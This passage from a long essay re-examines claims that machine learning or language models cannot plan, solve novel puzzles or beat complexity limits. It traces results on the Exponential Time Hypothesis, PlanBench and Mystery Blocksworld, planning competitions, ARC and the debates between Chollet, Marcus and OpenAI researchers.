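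*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a code designed to look random. A method could learn human behaviour well and still be useless on those examples, so it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

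Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Every step of the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

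The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't obvious, because people have little working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and without them the task can become unnatural, like predicting a coded message without the secret key. A repaired proof would also have to account for how every learning method favours some patterns over others. Image networks learn from photographs partly because their design suits photographs, and some design may similarly suit human behaviour.

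This objection invalidates the published proof but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either. The proof's mistake resembles the one in Edmonds's argument from the "No Free Lunch" theorems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even a correct proof that a problem is NP-hard would rule out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that no NP-hard problem has one. Computer scientists rely on many such conjectures because they have few ways to prove that a fast algorithm doesn't exist. In October 2026 several of these conjectures turned out to be false, including the famous Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

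The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a method that takes roughly 1.334ⁿ steps, or 3 trillion for 100 variables. By 2019 others had reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ, or 400 billion. The time these faster methods take still grows exponentially with n.

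In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The hypothesis covers algorithms nobody has found yet, but its support came from the failure of known ones. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong limits and could not be completely confident in a stronger version of ETH, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions in the near future.

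William Gasarch, who writes the same blog, later published a draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In the draft, written about two years earlier, he listed his reasons for believing several conjectures. Almost his only reason for believing ETH was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which he said was "not mathematical evidence". He thought P ≠ NP had better support, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give fast algorithms for a huge range of other problems.

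On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic published another a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model had found the central idea on 16 October without human input. Both companies provided computer-checked proofs. Two researchers soon posted simpler versions, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation.

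Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is 2 to the power

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

ETH requires the number multiplying n to stay above some fixed positive c. With base-2 logarithms, this number is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 when n is 2^65,536. It eventually falls below any positive c, so ETH is false.

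It also falls extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the puzzle). No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the programs engineers use for these puzzles. Those programs already solve many practical cases with millions of variables, because such cases are rarely the hardest ones.

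The refutation provides a substitute method in theory but changes nothing yet in practice. Two other conjectures on Gasarch's list were refuted the same month by similarly small margins. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. An Anthropic model reduced the exponent to 1.9992, which for a million numbers saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. That would barely affect a forecast that treated n² as a practical limit.

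Results that depended on ETH have lost their support, but that doesn't make them false. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP was still open when he wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026).

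Mathematicians have proved limits on their own methods too. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions the well-known result that a large family of proof techniques can't settle P versus NP in either direction. The result doesn't rule out that the question has an answer or that another kind of proof could establish it.

A proof about algorithms can rule out every method of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. Matrix multiplication, which combines two n-by-n tables of numbers, is an example. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since 1969. According to Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Google DeepMind got it below 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Gasarch had planned to wait about a month and,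 if nobody improved on 2.25, to start thinking it might be the best possible. A month without progress would have been weak evidence against the next idea. He had not expected a proof, but in November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for arithmetic circuits, which are procedures built from basic arithmetic operations.

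## What became of the claims that language models cannot plan or solve new puzzles?

Proofs about transformers can't show how well a trained model plans, so critics of LLMs also ran experiments. LLMs failed at planning problems that involved moving a few toy blocks and at visual puzzles that most people find easy, and these results looked especially bad for them until the autumn of 2024. Reasoning models then did far better on both within a few months, although researchers still disagree about how well these models plan.

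### Blocksworld and its disguise

In automated planning, a program receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. Blocksworld is the field's best-known toy problem. A single hand moves blocks on a table, holding one at a time, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

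Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned Blocksworld into a test for LLMs, with 600 problems of three to five blocks. They also made a disguised copy, called Mystery Blocksworld, by replacing the names of the actions and facts with misleading words. Here is one plan in both versions. The blue block starts on top of the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one:

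| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

In the disguised version, "object b craves object c" means that b is on top of c, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The prompt states every rule in these terms, so it contains all the information needed to solve the problem. An ordinary planning program treats the two versions as the same problem. A model that depends on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

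The early models did badly on both. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the plain problems after seeing one worked example, and its predecessor InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. On Mystery Blocksworld GPT-4 fell to 4.3%, and to 2% when the researchers used random strings instead of misleading words. The problems were small, since five blocks can form only 501 arrangements.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that by September 2024 the best LLM without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no such model had reached 5% on the disguised ones. To check whether the strange vocabulary was just confusing, the researchers gave GPT-4 a key that translated every Mystery term back into blocks, and it still solved only 10%.

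### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group built PlanBench. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued from results like these that LLMs can neither make plans nor check them by themselves.

One reason Kambhampati and colleagues gave was that an LLM takes the same time to produce each piece of text however hard the question is, so it can't be working through hard problems in a principled way. This argument, like the theorems about transformers that answer at once, doesn't cover a model that writes a long chain of thought. They anticipated this objection in a footnote, replying that prompting for a chain of thought, or training on step-by-step data, changes the question. They had also tried chain-of-thought prompts on planning problems and found them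 largely ineffective.

Their other reasons came from experiments. They took the collapse on Mystery Blocksworld as a sign that LLMs were doing "approximate retrieval", or recalling something close to a plan they had seen. They also tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it passed over correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones. They concluded that LLMs could not improve themselves by generating plans, criticising them and training on the ones that passed.

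Kambhampati did not think LLMs were useless for planning. He proposed pairing them with an external verifier, a program that knows the rules of the task:

1. The LLM proposes a plan.
2. The verifier goes through it action by action and checks that each action's conditions hold and that the last one reaches the goal.
3. If something fails, the verifier reports what went wrong and the LLM proposes another plan.
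4. The loop ends when a plan passes.

Any plan that comes out of this loop is correct, as long as the verifier's rules are right. The LLM only has to guess correctly occasionally. If each guess had an independent one-in-three chance of being right, ten guesses would include a correct plan 98% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the group's tests, the loop solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems, a big improvement for a model that failed most of them alone.

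So Kambhampati had named a substitute method himself, and it worked. He doubted that a model could answer without the verifier, but he expected a verifier to help in training, and noted that plans from the loop would be better training data than plans an LLM had approved itself. The published recipes for reasoning models use a related idea: a program checks the model's final answers during training and rewards the correct ones, and the finished model then answers without the program.

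### What o1 changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Kambhampati's group tested it within a week. With no worked example in the prompt, it solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. It still solved 37.3% of the problems in a new version disguised with random strings, which it could not have seen in training. Chain-of-thought prompts had done little for planning, so training a model to use a chain of thought evidently helped much more than prompting it to use one.

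The group also found that o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 plain problems with six to twenty blocks, each needing at least 20 steps. Yet a simple method solves every Blocksworld problem. The solver puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. A model that had learned this method and could keep track of the blocks would not get worse so quickly as problems grew.

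The researchers then changed 100 problems to make the goal impossible. The model correctly labelled 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. The researchers noted that OpenAI seemed to have limited how much o1-preview could write before answering, which may have lowered its scores.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a longer study, added a set of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. The model solved 94% of these, and 52% when they were disguised. Pairing it with a verifier raised its scores further, so Kambhampati's loop was still useful with a much better model generating the guesses. The group described o1 as "fundamentally different" from earlier LLMs and called it a large reasoning model. Whether such a model is still an LLM matters a lot for judging the original claim.

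### A contest against planning programs

Ordinary planning programs solve each PlanBench problem in a fraction of a second. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and the control of lifts. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps.

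Each model received the rules and the task in the formal language that planning programs use, two solved examples from other types of problem, and a list of common mistakes. It could not run code or use other tools. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers ran three planning programs on the same tasks, two of them winners in the 2023 competition, and gave each program 30 minutes per task. They also replaced all the names with random strings and tested the models again. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360:

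| System | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 has no special training in reasoning and failed every disguised task, much as Kambhampati would have predicted. All the models below it in the table are reasoning models.

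Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planning program is small and depends on the choice of problems. The model won easily at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 tasks to 23) and at tightening nuts with spanners that break after one use (45 to 30). It lost just as clearly at controlling planetary rovers (16 to 31) and lifts (36 to 45). Without the sandwich problems, the program would have won by 211 to 201. The model is about as good as the best planning programs on this mix of problems, which is already far better than failing with five blocks.

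The disguised tasks matter more for the argument about retrieval. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought and found that it often recognised a familiar problem under the random strings. It worked out, for example, that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. This happened with four of the eight types, so the model may have drawn on things it had read about those problems. But recognition explains little of its success, because replacing normal names with random strings lowered the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 on the four types it never recognised and from 104 to 97 on the four it did.

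A weaker form of the retrieval argument still holds. In Blocksworld, the model often started by putting every block on the table, a simple method it had probably read about. But it still had to carry out that method correctly for hundreds of steps, with blocks in an arrangement nobody had seen before. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lifts.

The test accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues think planning programs still have a decisive advantage there. The programs also run on one processor core, while the models need large computing clusters.

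Some recent models still do poorly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on Mystery Blocksworld. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into formal language and passed them to a planning program, the two together solved all of them. How a model is run can therefore matter as much as its generation, and handing the search to another program is still more reliable when someone can state the task formally.

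### Two less favourable studies

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Corrêa and colleagues. They broke planning into eight smaller skills and wrote 1,040 questions to test them. The best model overall, o1-preview, scored 89% on predicting an action's effects and 80% on choosing a next step towards the goal. It scored only 44% on listing every action possible in a given situation, and 12% on naming an action that can never become possible. Kokel and colleagues concluded that even the best current models "have a long way to go" before they can reason reliably about planning.

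Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview. The newest were the open models OpenAI released in August 2025. Of the 15, only DeepSeek-R1 appears in the table above. By the time they presented the work at a major conference in 2026, their statement about current models described an earlier generation.

The length limit probably mattered too. Kokel and colleagues let most models write at most 1,000 tokens, and OpenAI's open models 4,000. In the other study, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 tokens on a single disguised task. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3, scored lower than V3 on six of the eight skills. A likely reason is that it reached the limit before it reached an answer. It is useful to know how well models plan when they can't write much, but a test with this limit restricts the method that had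 raised the scores.

The scoring also gave no partial credit, so a model that listed nine of ten possible actions scored zero on that question. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) is harder to answer because it tested GPT-5 with a generous limit of 64,000 tokens. It used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 frame until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the solution, so a simple search program can solve any of them almost instantly. Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small Llama 3.1 8B, and did not let them write code.

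GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with the best of three prompts. When the researchers told it where it had gone wrong, gave it the length of the shortest solution and allowed three more attempts, it solved 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini solved at most 18% even with extra attempts, and Llama solved none. The most common failure was an illegal move, which means the model had lost track of where the tiles were.

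In a last experiment, the researchers removed that difficulty. They showed the models the current board and a list of legal moves, asked for one move, made it, and asked again. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking's attempts all ended because it returned to an earlier position.

This setup hurt the models because they lost any plan they had made in the previous request. But a solver doesn't need memory if it finds a shortest solution at every turn, because each move brings it one step closer and it never goes in circles. GPT-5-Thinking evidently didn't do that, so the result is evidence of weak search.

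GPT-5 solved 205 hard competition tasks but failed at the 8-puzzle, a children's puzzle. One plausible reason is that many competition tasks have a repetitive solution that a model can recognise and carry out at length, while the 8-puzzle requires more looking ahead. The competition results partly fit this explanation, since GPT-5 solved all 45 spanner tasks but only 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, where one careless push can make the game unwinnable. Neither of the less favourable studies tested a model from 2026, so they don't show whether newer models still have this weakness.

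### Chollet's puzzles

The second line of criticism came from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is a very easy one, with a digit for each colour, 0 for an empty cell and a slash between rows:

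| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 2 / 4 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Each coloured cell extends down to the bottom edge, so the answer is 0 0 2 / 4 0 2 / 4 0 2. The test has two coloured cells and the examples have only one each, so copying an example's output won't solve it. Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and less obvious rules, but they require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects. Every puzzle has its own rule, which makes it difficult to memorise solutions.

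In June 2024 Chollet and the businessman Mike Knoop launched a prize of over a million dollars for solving ARC. Chollet explained his reasoning that day to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. He described an LLM as a huge memory of small programs, or templates for solving problems. Given a question, it fetches the closest template and fills in the details. Training a bigger model on more data adds templates, which makes the model more useful. But in Chollet's view it doesn't add intelligence, which he defined as the ability to handle something new by putting together a new program on the spot.

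His favourite example was a simple code that shifts every letter along the alphabet. LLMs could decode messages with shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed with a shift of nine, though the method is the same. He also pointed to ARC, where LLMs could not solve puzzles that children could, despite having far more knowledge than a child. He ruled out the grid format as the cause because a model trained on some of the puzzles could easily solve small variations of them.

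Patel asked whether the biggest model might reach 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. He added that the method would matter, since a company could turn ARC into a memory test by training on millions of similar puzzles. Knoop expected the benchmark to last for years.

The most interesting disagreement was about what else people might add to an LLM. Patel reported that even friends who believed in scaling thought size was not enough. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of reasoning with correct results, and thought this would be fairly easy. Chollet answered that this was the hard part, and that only experiments would settle the question. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. Chollet was therefore right that larger models of the existing kind would not be enough, but he seems to have overestimated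 how long it would take to add the reinforcement learning.

### The method he preferred

Chollet himself proposed program search guided by deep learning. A program for an ARC puzzle is a sequence of simple operations, such as "mirror the grid" or "fill this shape". A computer can try sequences until one turns every example input into the right output. This needs only two or three examples, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 50 operations, there are about 300 million sequences of five steps and nearly 10¹⁷ of ten steps.

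Chollet wanted a neural network to suggest which operations to try. If it narrowed the choice to three at each step, a ten-step program would take at most 59,049 attempts. AlphaGo similarly used a neural network to suggest moves for a search to examine.

Simple program search had already outperformed LLMs on ARC. Within a week of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had built a rough version of Chollet's combination. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. His system solved about half of a public set of puzzles. When GPT-4o answered directly, it scored only 5% on a non-public set.

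### What o3 did, and Chollet's explanation

In December 2024 OpenAI had the prize's organisers test a new reasoning model, o3, on 100 non-public puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computation. Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and LLMs took four years to reach 5% before gaining more than 70 points within the year.

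OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. The organisers had no version without that training to compare it with, so they could not tell how much the training contributed to the score. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 53% at its medium setting, which is still about ten times GPT-4o's score but well short of 80%.

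In the organisers' analysis, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that nobody could have achieved it by putting more computing power into GPT-4. In his account, o3 overcame the weakness he had described because it could combine the programs it had stored into new ones. He suggested that it searched through many possible chains of thought for each puzzle, with a second model judging which were promising, perhaps somewhat like the tree search in AlphaZero. On this view, each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, and o3's method is close to the one he had recommended.

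He admitted that this account of the mechanism was speculation, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. Kambhampati's group had made a similar guess about o1. The 1,024 attempts are a simple kind of search, and they did raise the score. But later evidence suggests that a reasoning model doesn't need a separate search procedure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which learned to write long chains of thought only from rewards for correct answers. It writes one chain from start to finish, though it may revise its reasoning along the way. It scored 14% on ARC, nearly three times GPT-4o's result. DeepSeek had also tried tree search and could not get it to work well.

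R1-Zero also counts against another of Chollet's guesses, that such systems depend on chains of thought that human experts have written or labelled. This evidence doesn't show how o3 worked, but it makes Chollet's explanation less certain than his finding that something other than size made the difference.

### The later versions of ARC

Chollet did not consider o3 to be AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, which was then nearly ready. This forecast was right, and if anything generous, since the released o3 scored under 3%. The organisers have since replaced the test twice, and each version has lasted a shorter time:

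| Version | Early result | Later result | Time from release to later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0% | o3, preview version: 87.5% (December 2024) | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3: under 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Best models: under 1% | GPT-6 Astra: nearly complete (September 2026) | 6 months |

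Some of this speed-up may have come from more people working on ARC. Hardly anyone worked on it in 2020, and by 2026 the leading companies were reporting their scores on it. But each version was meant to be harder for AI than the one before.

ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into a series of small games on a grid, with no examples or instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. People can do this quite quickly, but in March 2026 the best models scored below 1%.

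The organisers based the score on how many actions a system took compared with people. A program that tries everything will eventually find a solution, but it scores low because it takes so many actions. The measure also fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning, because someone who understands a new game after 20 moves has learned more efficiently than someone who needs 2,000. The organisers expected efficiency in actions to distinguish people from AI systems even once the systems could finish the games.

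That expectation proved wrong in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, though its score varied with the harness. A system that needed far more actions than people would have scored badly even if it had won every game.

The measure counts moves in the game but not the computation between them, a limit that a forecaster could have noticed in advance. A reasoning model can study the board at length, consider several explanations of what it has seen and choose the move that would tell them apart. It can therefore make fewer moves by using more inference compute. People do this too, but they get tired, and a model can continue for as long as someone pays for it. So Astra's result shows that AI can learn an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person needs, but not that it does so with as little thinking.

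## Who was right when the method failed and the capability arrived?

Chollet and OpenAI's researchers agreed about what o3 could do but disagreed about what kind of system it was. Chollet had been right that LLMs could not solve his puzzles if o3 was a new kind of system, but wrong if it was an LLM with more training. More testing can't settle a dispute like this, because it depends on what counts as a different method.

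### Was o3 a new method?

In ARC Prize's analysis, Chollet wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT models "proves that architecture is everything". But Nat McAleese of OpenAI, quoted in *o3, Oh My* (Mowshowitz, 2024), said that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. When OpenAI released o3, it likewise reported that more reinforcement learning kept improving the model, much as more text training had improved the GPT series.

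Both accounts could be true. McAleese described how OpenAI trained the model, and Chollet described what it does when it answers. A network could learn from rewards alone to try several approaches within one chain of thought, which is a kind of search. The accounts conflict only over Chollet's suggestion that a second model guided the search.

Chollet argued that o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a puzzle because it had to explore an enormous number of paths. ARC Prize's figures suggest the simpler explanation that most of the tokens came from attempting each puzzle many times. On the 100 non-public puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with six attempts at each puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024 attempts. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt, which is a plausible length for a single chain of thought, though o3 could still have searched within each attempt.

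"Architecture" usually means the layout of a network. OpenAI has not published o3's layout, but DeepSeek's R1 has the same layout as V3, the ordinary LLM it came from, and differs only in its parameter values. Chollet's sentence is easier to defend if architecture also includes how a model is trained and run. After reading Chollet's analysis, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was no longer sure o3 "even qualifies as an LLM", because it seemed to do much more than predict the next token.

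Chollet did not claim that o3 was exactly the method he had recommended. He had wanted programs that a computer could run and check against the example grids. A computer can't check a chain of thought that way, so he thought another model would have to judge it and might do so badly on unfamiliar problems.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as logic and ordinary computer code. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that prominent machine learning researchers spent decades trying to suppress this idea and then accidentally proved it right, because the newest models do better when they can use symbolic tools such as a Python interpreter.

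Tools raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, from 25.4% to 38.6%, according to Scientific American. But the tools included web search as well as code, and looking up a fact is not symbolic reasoning, so the gain doesn't show how much symbolic reasoning contributed.

Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he wrote in the paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that researchers should keep deep learning but treat it as "one tool among many". It is unfair to remember him as simply rejecting neural networks.

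The best reply to Marcus is that in these systems the neural network does most of what he thought needed symbols. In a traditional hybrid, people write the rules and decide when the system will use them. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools. The model writes the code itself, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for arguing that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". A model that has learned to write code contains little that anyone crafted by hand, so Sutton could accept o3 without changing his mind.

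Models also do a lot without tools, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning results show. But GPT-5.4 did far better with a planning program than alone. This supports Marcus's advice to combine networks with symbolic programs more than his view of what networks cannot do by themselves.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus calls the combination a starting point, not a panacea, and says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is impressive but still makes plenty of mistakes. In a later post, he denies seeing the companies' use of such tools as a failure.

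### How to win by moving the boundary

Chollet and Marcus can each be right or wrong about the same system, depending on what the labels mean:

| Label | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | A network trained only to predict text. o3 is something else, so Chollet was right. | Any network that writes its answer one token at a time. o3 is an LLM, so Chollet was wrong. |
| Neurosymbolic AI | A network combined with rules that people wrote for the task. o3 doesn't qualify, so Marcus was not vindicated. | Any network that can call on a symbolic program. o3 with tools qualifies, so Marcus was vindicated. |

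The narrow meaning of "LLM" excludes the original ChatGPT, since OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful. That would be odd, because critics of LLMs had systems like ChatGPT in mind. The broad meaning of "neurosymbolic" includes too much. It covers AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a hand-written tree search, so under that meaning Marcus would have been right since 2016.

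Specialists don't agree on the second label either. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar about combining deep learning with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. The word "actual" suggests they thought others were using the term too loosely.

As with earlier disputed modifications, we can check whether the critic's reason still applies, but this helps only if the reason was precise. Chollet argued that an LLM retrieves stored templates and can't assemble new ones. That claim may be true of networks trained mainly on text and false of the same networks after reinforcement learning. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a summary of his 2024 interview, describes him as sceptical about "LLM-based/LLM-only/Scaling-driven approaches". The differences between these three labels hardly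 mattered before reasoning models appeared, but they matter for o3, which is based on an LLM, may not be only an LLM, and is driven by scaling if scaling up reinforcement learning counts.

Critics can also redefine the capability after a system achieves it. Chollet seems not to have done this with ARC, although it could look that way. In January 2025 he wrote, in a comment that Willison reproduces, that passing the first ARC test shows some ability to adapt but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". Noam Brown of OpenAI pointed out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating ARC would not mean AGI.

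### Holding critics to what they wrote

Armstrong and colleagues make it harder to change a claim afterwards. They turn each argument into a statement that events could prove false, using only what the critic published at the time. They look for the most reasonable version of the claim, since an opponent will be tempted to exaggerate it and a supporter to water it down. They also try to judge it by what people knew then, because hindsight makes the outcome look obvious.

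They apply this even to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment that seems to predict nothing. Searle imagined following written instructions that let him answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. He argued in 1980 that a computer could similarly behave just like a person and still understand nothing, which puts no limit on what computers can do. But his paper also criticised the AI research of the day, and Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions from it:

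- Philosophical work on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who read understanding into simple symbol-handling programs will not succeed with that approach.
- A project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that uses standard programming.

They count the first two as correct because the field moved away from symbolic AI. This shift is good evidence for the second, but it doesn't show that philosophy helped. They thought it was too early to judge the third, which has since become a boundary problem itself. Today's neural networks borrow loosely from the brain but run as software on ordinary chips, so either of Searle's imagined teams could claim them.

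Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right about the AI of 1965, and for the right reasons, but pushed his predictions to extremes. They disregard his later statement that he had never claimed AI's goals were impossible, because his 1965 paper strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

Muehlhauser reads the same paper more generously. He thinks Dreyfus worded it carelessly and used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus was criticising a method, not computers in general. But if only the method were at fault, different programs would have been enough. Dreyfus looked to non-digital machines instead, so the reading by Armstrong and colleagues fits the text better.

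### A survey question that changed as people repeated it

Readers can turn even a careful claim about a method into a claim about a capability. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two thirds worked in academia, and a fifth were students. In the best-known result, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

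The question covers all current approaches, not just LLMs. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models in the headline. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went further and said the respondents had been asked about scaling up LLMs. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, quotes the wording correctly but uses the result as evidence in a dispute about how soon AGI will arrive.

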